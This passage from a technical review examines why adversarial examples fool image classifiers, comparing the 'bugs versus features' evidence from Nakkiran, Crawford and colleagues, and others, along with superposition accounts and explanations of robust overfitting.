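Nakkiran suspected that PGD often adds features of the target class as a side effect. A step that pushes a dog towards "aeroplane" may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a weak but real sign of an aeroplane, so other networks will respond to it too. To avoid such features, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. His attack searches for a small change that makes the attacked network choose the target class while the other ten keep choosing the correct one. This rules out features that all the networks respond to, so the change has to exploit something peculiar to the attacked network.

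The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD, with results given as percentages. The limit on perturbation size was 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ2 limit is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

| | PGD, ℓ∞ | Nakkiran, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Nakkiran, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Transfers to a new network | 52.1 | 0.8 | 82.5 | 1.7 |
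| Shifted dataset: correct label on clean images | 23.7 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 2.8 |
| Shifted dataset: shifted label on clean images | 40.4 | 75.9 | 27.3 | 70.8 |

The new network in the transfer test was not used to construct the perturbations. Perturbations that did not fool the ten networks used in construction could still have fooled this eleventh one, but they hardly ever did.

For the last two rows, Nakkiran trained classifiers on shifted datasets made with each attack. The classifier trained on his ℓ∞ perturbations labelled only 2.5 per cent of clean test images correctly, because it had learned the wrong labels for the visible objects. Even the ℓ∞ classifier trained with ordinary PGD perturbations gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. The preference that Ilyas and colleagues reported for perturbation features over visible ones therefore depends on the attack settings.

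Because this attack keeps the other networks on the correct answer, it may strengthen the dog features in a picture of a dog as well as leave out features of the target class. That would make the visible object an easier cue and lower clean accuracy. A random-target dataset avoids this problem because dog features do not predict the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with both kinds of dataset. With random targets, Nakkiran's perturbations gave a clean accuracy of 11.3 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent for ordinary PGD. With shifted targets, the figures were 7.8 and 33.4 per cent. The random-target result is close to guessing, so these perturbations contain almost nothing about the target class that a new network can learn.

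### Adversarial squares

Nakkiran's second piece of evidence is a dataset of all-white and all-black images the size of those in CIFAR-10. Every pixel value is +1 in a white image and −1 in a black one, plus random noise of at most 0.1 in either direction. One label in ten is wrong. The data doesn't make the task fragile, because a linear classifier based on overall brightness separates the two colours perfectly even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9.

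Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image, although the linear classifier withstands one 90 times as large. The network had been robust after one epoch. It first learned to distinguish black from white, then became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. In this case overfitting produced the adversarial examples without any contribution from features of the other class.

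The pixel noise is as necessary as the label noise, because without it all white images would be identical, and no network could fit two different labels for the same image. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in each value, so an attacker allowed a perturbation of 0.2 can turn any white test image into an exact copy of a white training image labelled "black". Every classifier that has fitted such an image is vulnerable at that size, whatever its architecture. But this doesn't explain why 0.01 was enough. A network could in principle fit each wrong label by changing its prediction only in a tiny region around that image, and stay robust everywhere else. Nakkiran's network must have fitted the wrong labels in a way that brought its decision boundary close to nearly every image.

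The idea that fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples is older than the squares. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) argued that any method which fits its training data exactly must have abundant adversarial examples if some of the labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version for finite training sets. Let $\eta$ be the share of wrong labels and $C$ a region that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the data. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover $C$. If the number of training images $m$ satisfies

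$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an attacker with perturbations of size $\rho$ can fool every classifier that fits the training labels on at least a share $\mu(C)/4$ of inputs.

For the squares, the theorem gives a useful guarantee at $\rho = 0.2$ but not at $\rho = 0.01$. A ball in the ℓ∞ norm is a cube, and at $\rho = 0.2$ one cube covers all white images and another covers all black ones. With $N = 2$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 960 training images are enough for the guarantee to hold. At $\rho = 0.01$, covering the same images takes about $20^{3072}$ cubes for each colour, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any realistic training set. Paleka and Sanyal report the same problem for MNIST, where the guarantee would require more than $10^{784}$ images, although the effect is already visible with 50,000.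 They also constructed data on which a classifier can fit wrong labels and remain robust, so no general theorem could do much better. The damage from label noise must therefore depend on the kind of solution that training tends to find.

This leaves open how much of the fragility of CIFAR-10 classifiers comes from wrong labels. Like the squares, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) supports the principle that a model that fits noise without losing ordinary accuracy can become extremely vulnerable, even if the true function is robust. But *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) notes that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them. Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labelling mistakes do less harm than the same rate of random errors, the kind Nakkiran used.

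### The reply of Ilyas and colleagues

Engstrom and colleagues, the same group as Ilyas and colleagues, accepted both of Nakkiran's results and called the squares a neat demonstration. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claimed that models would remain vulnerable even if researchers removed every bug, because attackers could still exploit useful non-robust features. Nakkiran doesn't dispute this. He thinks standard PGD finds features and a different search finds bugs, which are also plentiful.

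They disagree more about what a feature is. Nakkiran considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty because every dataset has features that meet it. Changing the values of any robust feature only at points slightly away from the real data produces a feature that predicts the class just as well on ordinary images but fails under attack. Even the squares contain non-robust features by that definition, so his claim that they have none relies on an informal idea of what belongs to the data.

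### Measuring the effect on other models

If both kinds of adversarial example exist, one can ask how often an ordinary attack produces each. Crawford and colleagues built a measure for this from the idea behind Nakkiran's attack. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same recipe and different random seeds, and averaged the four networks' output probabilities. They then compared this average, $\tilde f$, on the original image $x$ and on the adversarial example $x'$:

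$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and largest when they put all their weight on different classes. The denominator is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs on a clean image of the original class $y$ and a clean image of the target class $t$. Dividing by this average corrects for the larger distances that confident networks give. If an attack that gets a dog classified as a cat has a score of 1, the other networks' outputs have changed as much as they typically differ between a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means that their outputs have barely changed, which Crawford and colleagues interpret as an adversarial bug.

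The table gives their results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step targeted PGD attack. The last two columns show the percentage of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.01 and below 0.10. There is no natural cut-off between bugs and features, and Crawford and colleagues think the two probably lie on a continuum.

| Training | ε | Robust accuracy (%) | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
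|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5 | 23.1 | 64.3 |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 39.6 |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.5 |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8 | 9.0 | 42.8 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6 | 9.0 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

For the standard network, weak attacks produce mostly low scores and strong ones almost none. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs need smaller perturbations than features do, and that gradient attacks tend to change features once the perturbation limit is large enough. But the standard network still has bugs at 8/255. Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network on 98.6 per cent of images at that limit, with perturbations that hardly ever transferred. PGD keeps increasing the probability of the target class after it has succeeded,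 so at a larger limit it will add features even where a bug would have been enough. The shares therefore describe what PGD does at a given ε, not how many bugs a network has.

Adversarial training shifts the whole pattern to larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues stress that this protects the network, since few attacks of either kind succeed at small ε. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network scored below 0.10, compared with 0.2 per cent for the standard one. On SVHN the two shares at 8/255 were almost equal, at 9.4 and 10.3 per cent. The high CIFAR-10 share gives reason to doubt that all perturbations in adversarial training carry features of the target class. The researchers did not compare checkpoints from the same run, so their results don't show whether the share changes as a network overfits.

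### Random changes and sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of adversarial example react differently to small random changes. They had trained their network on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, which favours features that survive these changes. An adversarial example that relies on learned features should therefore survive them too. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual size, 95.1 per cent of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label after the random changes. Only 3.9 per cent of the examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7 per cent went back to the correct label.

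The contrast is large, but it involves examples designed not to transfer. Nakkiran's method also pushes other networks towards the correct class, which may make the examples more likely to return to that class. The low-scoring examples that PGD finds on its own might be less fragile.

A bug that disappears when the image shifts slightly should occupy only a small region of the space of images. Crawford and colleagues tested this by plotting the loss for the target label around individual examples, along two random directions. The loss formed a sharp, narrow minimum around a low-scoring example, but around a high-scoring one it was about as flat as the loss for the correct label around a natural image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a related pattern on CIFAR-10. Decision boundaries were more curved between a test image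 and an adversarial example than between two test images, and adversarial training flattened both kinds of boundary and moved them further from the images.

Paiton and colleagues found that, from a typical test image, the decision boundary stayed close in dozens of mutually perpendicular directions, and its distance changed smoothly between most of them. This doesn't fit the view that adversarial examples occupy small, isolated regions. But the study did not separate bugs from feature-based examples, so bugs could still be exceptions that do occupy such regions.

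### Sharpness-aware minimization

If bugs sit in sharp minima, a training method that discourages sharpness might remove them. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, looks for parameters that still give a low loss after a small change to them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le r} L(\theta+v,\,x,\,y)\right].$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, but the worst-case change $v$ applies to the model's parameters instead of the images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) found that SAM alone makes networks somewhat more robust without reducing clean accuracy, and concluded that SAM leads them to learn robust features.

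Crawford and colleagues reach a different conclusion. At ε = 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent and cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent. They then measured how large a perturbation must be to manipulate features. Their attack took its gradients from the other four networks and counted as successful when it fooled the network under test. The average size needed was 0.013, or about 3/255, for both standard and SAM-trained networks, and 0.051 for adversarially trained ones. The pattern was the same on SVHN. SAM seems to remove bugs but leave the features as fragile as before, which would also explain why it doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

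Part of the fall in low scores may occur because SAM makes networks more alike. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the decision regions of networks trained from different seeds. Two ResNet-18 networks agreed on 83.7 per cent of tested points after standard training and 87.2 per cent after training with SAM. Greater similarity would let more adversarial examples transfer between networks, which would raise scores without removing any bug. But it would not by itself raise robust accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, so SAM probably does remove some weaknesses. The unchanged figure of 0.013 is the better evidence that these weaknesses are not fragile features.

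### Robust datasets

Ilyas and colleagues had also tried to build a training set that contains only robust features. They altered each image until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it matched its representation of a target image, then gave the altered image the target's label. Standard training on these images produced a partly robust classifier. Engstrom and colleagues took this as proof that a network's fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

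Training on such a dataset gives limited robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the trained network had a robust accuracy of 42.2 per cent at ε = 3/255 and 2.0 per cent at 8/255, compared with 83.2 and 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. Bugs could explain the gap if the robust dataset removed fragile features but didn't protect against quirks. But at 8/255 only 9.6 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues then used the new network to build a second dataset by the same method. Its images looked like those made with an ordinary network, without the visible traces of the target class that a robust network leaves. They conclude that non-robust features had returned, because a dataset cannot determine how a network processes its images, and a robust feature can be made up of several fragile ones.

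The second dataset supports this conclusion better than the scores do. As with the standard network, PGD may have added features at 8/255 when a bug would have been enough. At 3/255, where the gap is already 41 percentage points, 40.3 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, almost the same share as for a network trained on the original data. Bugs may therefore account for part of that gap.

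### Does transfer between seeds mark a real feature?

All of these results depend on the assumption that an adversarial example contains a real feature if it also changes the output of networks trained from other random seeds, and a bug if it doesn't. Crawford and colleagues justify this by citing findings such as Somepalli and colleagues' result that networks trained from different seeds end up with similar decision boundaries. But Somepalli and colleagues measured agreement on planes through three training images. Adversarial perturbations leave those planes, and networks that agree between natural images may still disagree in the directions an attack takes.

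Real features can also produce low scores. Suppose the attacked network gives a picture a 51 per cent chance of being a dog and a 49 per cent chance of being a cat. A very weak cat feature is enough to reverse the order. If the other networks start at 60 to 40 and the same feature moves them to 58 to 42, they still classify the picture as a dog, and the score is about 0.02 if the networks are normally confident. The perturbation would count as a bug under this measure, although the attack added only a cat feature. Such cases should be most common at small ε, which is also where Crawford and colleagues found most of their low scores.

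A feature may also be real without every network learning it. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which two models are trained on separate subsets of the input features. Both models rely on real patterns, but an attack on one would not affect the other. In an actual experiment, two models with the same inputs were each still vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones. Networks that share an architecture and a training recipe, as Crawford and colleagues' networks did, are less likely to differ in this way, but they may still learn different weaker features.

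High scores have the opposite problem, since different networks can make the same mistakes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied an artificial task with a known correct answer for every possible input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. Their networks had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. This forces the classes to share directions inside the network, a condition called superposition, so evidence for one class also affects the scores of others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also attributes adversarial examples to this interference.

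Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network changed its answer while the correct class stayed the same. Whether these attacks transferred between networks trained from different seeds depended on the training data. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, each network arranged the classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks all arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. When the networks had enough dimensions to keep the classes separate, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The weakness therefore came from the way the networks compressed their inputs, but most of the attacks that transferred would have been attributed to features of the data under Crawford and colleagues' measure.

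It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues could predict an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when they forced the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The arrangement of the classes was similar across seeds in both cases.

Transfer can also vary with training settings when the data stay the same. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs, using different random weights and different batches of images. Before training, the adversarial directions of two networks were almost perpendicular. In one experiment, the angle between them fell below 40 degrees after a single training step, although both networks' accuracy was still at chance. In another, with aeroplanes and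 cars, changing only the learning rate greatly changed the final angle but hardly affected accuracy. BenShmuel treated opposite directions as aligned, so the angles overstate the similarity. An attack that pushes one network towards "cat" might push the other towards "dog". The early alignment may also reflect a real but crude difference between the average cat and the average dog picture, which the networks cannot yet use.

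Wrong labels are a more direct source of shared mistakes. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, keeping the errors the same for every seed. Wide networks fitted almost all of the errors and still ended up with similar decision regions. Networks barely large enough to fit the data had fragmented regions that varied from seed to seed. If several large networks memorize the same mislabelled picture, an attack that exploits this memorization may fool all of them and receive a high score. The squares could produce the same result, because every network would be trained on the same wrong labels.

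Training the comparison networks on separate samples of images would rule out such mistakes, because the networks would then learn the same true patterns but not the same individual labelling errors. One could also adapt the relabelling experiment as a check, by sorting PGD's examples by score, training one classifier on the low-scoring group and another on the high-scoring group, and comparing their accuracy on clean images. Crawford and colleagues made this comparison only between ordinary PGD examples and those made with Nakkiran's method. Their measure is therefore most reliable at the extremes, and many of the examples that PGD finds at small ε could be either bugs or weak features.

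## The view that the features are useful only to some models

Some researchers accept that classifiers can learn from perturbations but doubt that the perturbations contain features of cats or dogs in any ordinary sense. Anything that predicts the label is a feature under the formal definition, and the relabelling experiments described so far all used supervised classification, in which a network learns from labelled images. The network might be learning a shortcut that only such classifiers use, a side effect of how networks store information, or a fragment of something that people would recognize.

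### Other kinds of learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help any reasonable way of learning from images. They compared non-robust features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that someone plants in training images so that a model links them to a class. A backdoor also predicts the label, even though it isn't a feature of the objects in that class.

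They tested this with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar ones to different pictures. In masked image modelling, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise. A linear classifier then learns to predict labels from the trained network's internal representation.

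Their non-robust dataset resembles the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. Starting from a random image, say of a truck, they changed it by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm so that an ordinary classifier represented it as much like a given cat picture as possible. They then labelled it "cat". They also built a robust dataset, using an adversarially trained classifier and no limit on the change. Each method learned from these datasets and then classified clean test images. Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached after training on the original images:

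$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the constructed dataset}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}.$$

The table gives the scores reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Masked modelling | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
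| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

The non-robust features lose much, but not all, of their usefulness outside supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, all three self-supervised methods scored above 0.2, the most that guessing would score for any method that classifies at least half of the test images correctly after normal training.

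Part of the loss may come from the design of the test. Self-supervised methods learn representations without labels, so nothing in their training favors a faint pattern on a truck over the truck itself. A masked model's error barely changes if it ignores such a small perturbation, and contrastive learning deliberately alters its images. The representation may therefore no longer contain the pattern when the linear classifier is trained on the labels. The robust dataset avoids this problem because the visible content of its images matches their labels.

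A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues made perturbations against a contrastive model and trained new models on the results. When they started from natural images, contrastive learning reached 41.8 per cent accuracy, but supervised learning only 22.2 per cent. Supervised learning can use any pattern that predicts the labels, so these perturbations probably contained little that helps an ordinary classifier. However, a contrastive model learns to tell individual pictures apart, so attacks on it may add details of one particular cat picture and little that all cats share.

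Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. This result depends partly on what the attack tries to change. Attacking the usual contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent, while pushing an image's representation away from that of the original lowered it to 33.2 per cent and attacking the classification loss lowered it to 0.8 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the distinction between learning methods is not absolute.

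The comparison with backdoors has a weakness. A planted pattern doesn't occur in clean pictures, so learning it doesn't help a model classify them. But classifiers trained on relabelled data can classify clean pictures, so at least some of the patterns they use must occur in those pictures.

Whether these patterns would help a diffusion model doesn't matter for robust overfitting, because adversarial training is supervised classification. The false-mapping explanation only requires that perturbations contain patterns that supervised classifiers use to recognize the target class and that also occur in new pictures of that class. The supervised score of 0.914 supports this assumption for attacks on ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that attacks on adversarially trained networks contain the same kind of pattern.

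### Superposition

The superposition account explains how an attack can succeed without adding anything from the target class. A layer can usually store more features than it has dimensions because only a few of those features are present in any one picture. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 dimensions.

Suppose a network stores evidence for dogs, cats and trucks in two dimensions, along the directions

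$$v_{dog}=(1,\,0),\qquad v_{cat}=(0,\,1),\qquad v_{truck}=(-0.6,\,0.8).$$

The network multiplies each direction by the amount of evidence for that class and adds up the results. The score for a class is the inner product of this sum with the direction of the class. If $d$, $c$ and $t$ are the amounts of dog, cat and truck evidence, the scores are

$$s_{dog}=d-0.6t,\qquad s_{cat}=c+0.8t,\qquad s_{truck}=t-0.6d+0.8c.$$

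A picture with evidence for only one class always gets the right label. A picture with 1.0 of dog evidence, 0.6 of cat evidence and no truck evidence scores 1.0 for dog, 0.6 for cat and −0.12 for truck. If an attacker adds 0.3 of truck evidence, the scores become 0.82 for dog, 0.84 for cat and 0.18 for truck, so the network labels the picture "cat". The attacker has added no cat evidence, and the dog evidence is still the strongest.

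An ordinary attack is not constrained to avoid cat evidence. Stevinson and colleagues proved that in a linear network like this one, the best ℓ2 perturbation changes the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(v_{target}-v_{source})$. For every unit of cat evidence it adds, an attack that turns a dog into a cat removes one unit of dog evidence and adds 1.4 units of truck evidence. In their artificial task, PGD perturbations closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. They saw a similar mixture in image classifiers with a very narrow final layer, where an attack that turned a truck into a car also weakened the evidence for "horse" and strengthened it for "ship".

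In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and vulnerability affect each other. Most of their evidence comes from toy models that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and are trained to reconstruct them. These models store more features when the features are rarer. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, except for a dip where the model arranged them in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number stored.

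Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpreted as evidence of less superposition. This measure is indirect, since the activity of a network that discards information might also be easier to reconstruct. PGD also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference would produce such an increase, but so would an attack that added real features of several classes.

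*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. It measures the number of features a layer effectively uses as

$$F = e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder. Superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut $F$ by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Across the experiments, wide networks with easy tasks tended to gain features, and narrow networks with hard tasks tended to lose them. This could reconcile the result with that of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR-10. But it also means that adversarial training need not work by reducing superposition.

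In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training makes a model drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer to store. The experiments again used toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly those 70. At two of the levels, the ordinary model dropped none.

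The set-up almost guarantees this outcome. The attack could change an input by 10 per cent of the average input's length, which is about 1.3 when one feature in five is active. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack could erase or imitate any weak feature, and a model loses little by ignoring it. The toy models also reconstruct their inputs and don't classify them, so "non-robust" here means weak and doesn't imply that a feature predicts a class. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it explains what happens in image classifiers. If it does, less superposition would result from dropping fragile features and might not be what makes the models robust.

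### Fragments of larger patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns. For example, a cat's face is a robust pattern, and the whiskers are a small part that an attacker can easily change. Such a part looks meaningless when it appears alone in a perturbation. Springer and colleagues call features that respond to these parts entangled, and contrast them with features that respond to artefacts of the dataset, such as a camera setting that happens to be common in cat pictures.

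To look for entangled features, they trained classifiers on relabelled data and tested them on pictures meant to contain only robust features. They made these pictures from test images, using the same method used to make a robust dataset. If the classifiers had learned only artefacts, they should have done no better than guessing.

With random targets, the classifiers got 21 to 23 per cent of these CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With shifted targets, which rule out leakage of robust features, accuracy was only 11 to 14 per cent. But a classifier trained on shifted targets also learns to match the visible patterns with the wrong labels, so without entangled features its accuracy should fall below 10 per cent. The margin over guessing was small on CIFAR-10 but larger on ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes: shifted targets gave 22 to 24 per cent, compared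 with 11 per cent for guessing.

The argument assumes that the test images contain no useful patterns other than robust ones and their parts. Crawford and colleagues' work on robust datasets gives a reason to doubt this, since they concluded that a robust feature can be made up of several fragile ones. If copying a robust network's representation also copies fragile patterns that aren't part of anything people would recognize, the classifiers would again do better than chance.

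The fragment view can also explain why transfer is imperfect. One network may learn to recognize a dog by its nose and another by the texture of its fur, so an attack that alters the nose won't always fool the second. A slightly robust network should rely on larger patterns that more networks share. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks made against ordinary networks mostly failed to transfer, while those made against slightly robust networks transferred far more often. Attacks transferred best from networks adversarially trained with an ℓ2 limit of about 1/16.

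Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found that the effect of fine patterns can depend on the picture around them. They collected 2,140 ImageNet pictures that a robust ResNet-50 classified correctly and an ordinary one did not. Removing the fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer in 31.8 per cent of them. When they added this detail to other pictures, the wrong label transferred only 0.17 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that a feature such as a whisker counts for little without a face around it. But both networks already classified those other pictures correctly, so the networks may have been hard to mislead on them with any pattern.

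### Where the predictions differ

| View | Transfer between models | Training on relabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the target class | Good if the models learn the same features | Works for any method that can detect the features |
| Supervised shortcuts | Good between supervised classifiers, poor between learning methods | Works for supervised learning, much less for other methods |
| Superposition | Good if networks arrange their features alike | Works if the perturbations also add evidence for the target class |
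| Fragments of larger patterns | Partial between ordinary networks, better from slightly robust ones | Works, and carries over to pictures with only robust features |

All four views allow supervised classifiers to learn from relabelled data, so the original experiment cannot distinguish between them. Even superposition allows it. In the two-dimensional example, attacks of equal size that turn dogs and trucks into cats add, on average, about twice as much cat evidence as truck evidence, so a new classifier could learn what cats look like. If the attacks added only truck evidence, the classifier would learn to call trucks "cats" and do badly on clean pictures. The accuracy achieved by training on real relabelled data therefore limits how much of an ordinary attack can be pure interference.

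Mistakes on clean pictures are a better test of whether perturbations contain features of the target class or work through interference. In Fowl and colleagues' poisoning experiments, the network trained on perturbed pictures mistook clean members of the target class for the original class, which supports the view that perturbations contain target-class features. If perturbations work through interference, a network trained on dogs pushed towards "cat" should also mistake members of unrelated classes, such as trucks, for dogs. Counting the mistakes for every class would show whether interference also plays a part.

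The shortcut and fragment views differ most over self-supervised models. A model that learned to represent whole cats without labels should respond to parts of cats, but not to a shortcut specific to supervised learning. Li and colleagues found poor transfer, which favours the shortcut view. However, they made their supervised attacks against ordinary networks, which Springer and colleagues found to be poor sources for targeted attacks. A fairer test of the fragment view would use a slightly robust supervised network as the source. If that view is right, transfer should clearly improve.

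## Robust overfitting as false learning of target-class features

Wang and colleagues blame robust overfitting on false mappings, such as a learned link between cat features and the label "dog". Their account assumes that perturbations carry target-class features during adversarial training, as well as in attacks on ordinary networks.

### From a training dog to a test cat

Early in training, when the learning rate is high, the attack adds a faint cat pattern to a training image of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. The next update should correct the mistake, but the update steps are too large for the network to fit such images one by one. It classifies an attacked dog image correctly only if robust features, such as the dog's visible shape, outweigh the added pattern.

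After learning-rate decay, the network can draw a more intricate decision boundary around individual training images. It learns to classify the attacked dog image as "dog" even though the cat pattern is still there, which raises robust accuracy on the training images. Wang and colleagues argue that it does this by falsely linking the cat pattern itself with the label "dog".

The damage appears when someone attacks a new picture of a cat to make the network answer "dog". Before the decay, the attacker had to add dog patterns. Afterwards, the attacker can strengthen the cat pattern that the network has linked with "dog". Such patterns should be easier to find when the search starts from a cat, so more attacks succeed and robust test accuracy falls. Wang and colleagues also report that successful attacks on test images contain less of the target class as overfitting gets worse.

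It is unclear how a network could learn this and still recognize unaltered cats. The network that Fowl and colleagues trained on fixed perturbations learned a false mapping and classified clean cats as dogs, whereas clean accuracy usually does not fall much during robust overfitting. Perhaps a robustly overfitted network reverses the meaning of the pattern only when the pattern is unnaturally strong.

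A made-up example shows how that could work. Let $v$ be the visible evidence for "cat" and $g$ the amount of the faint cat pattern. The network outputs "cat" if $v + h(g)$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker can raise or lower $g$ by up to 2. A training dog has $v=-1$ and $g=0$, and a test cat has $v=2$ and $g=0.5$.

Before the decay, $h(g)=g$. Raising $g$ to 2 gives the dog a score of 1, so the network classifies it as a cat. The network still classifies the test cat correctly, because even the worst change, lowering $g$ to −1.5, leaves it with a score of 0.5.

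After the decay, suppose the network has learned

$$h(g)=\begin{cases} g & \text{if } g\le 0.5,\\ -g & \text{if } g>0.5.\end{cases}$$

The network has now fitted the training dog, because the attacker can raise its score no higher than −0.5. The unaltered cat still scores 2.5. But if the attacker makes the cat more cat-like by raising its $g$ from 0.5 to 2.5, its score drops to −0.5 and the network classifies it as a dog.

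Reversing the pattern at every strength, with $h(g)=-g$, would not have helped in training. The attacker could have lowered the dog's $g$ to −2 and again achieved a score of 1. Because adversarial training keeps making new perturbations, a false mapping has to depend on the strength of the pattern or on the rest of the picture.

A modest number of unperturbed images can also keep the false mapping from ruining a network's accuracy on clean images. When Fowl and colleagues left 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images unperturbed, a network trained on all the images reached 85.34 per cent accuracy on clean test images, compared with 82.30 per cent for training on the unperturbed images alone. The researchers did not test whether the network still associated the pattern with the wrong class when the pattern was stronger than usual.

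### Balance and imbalance

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between two algorithms, a trainer that updates the network and an attacker that perturbs the images. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, robust accuracy levels off because the attacker keeps finding non-robust features that the trainer can't fit, while the trainer relies on robust features that the attacker can't reverse. They call this a balance, which refers to the steady accuracy and not to a proven equilibrium, since the parameters still change at every update.

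Learning-rate decay makes the trainer stronger, while the attacker keeps the same ε and number of steps. The trainer can then fit perturbations that used to defeat it, so the two are no longer balanced. Ordinary training has no attacker and therefore no such perturbations to fit, which would explain why it seldom overfits harmfully. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier theoretical work on simple models, in which alternating updates can miss the robust solution because the trainer falsely fits non-robust features.

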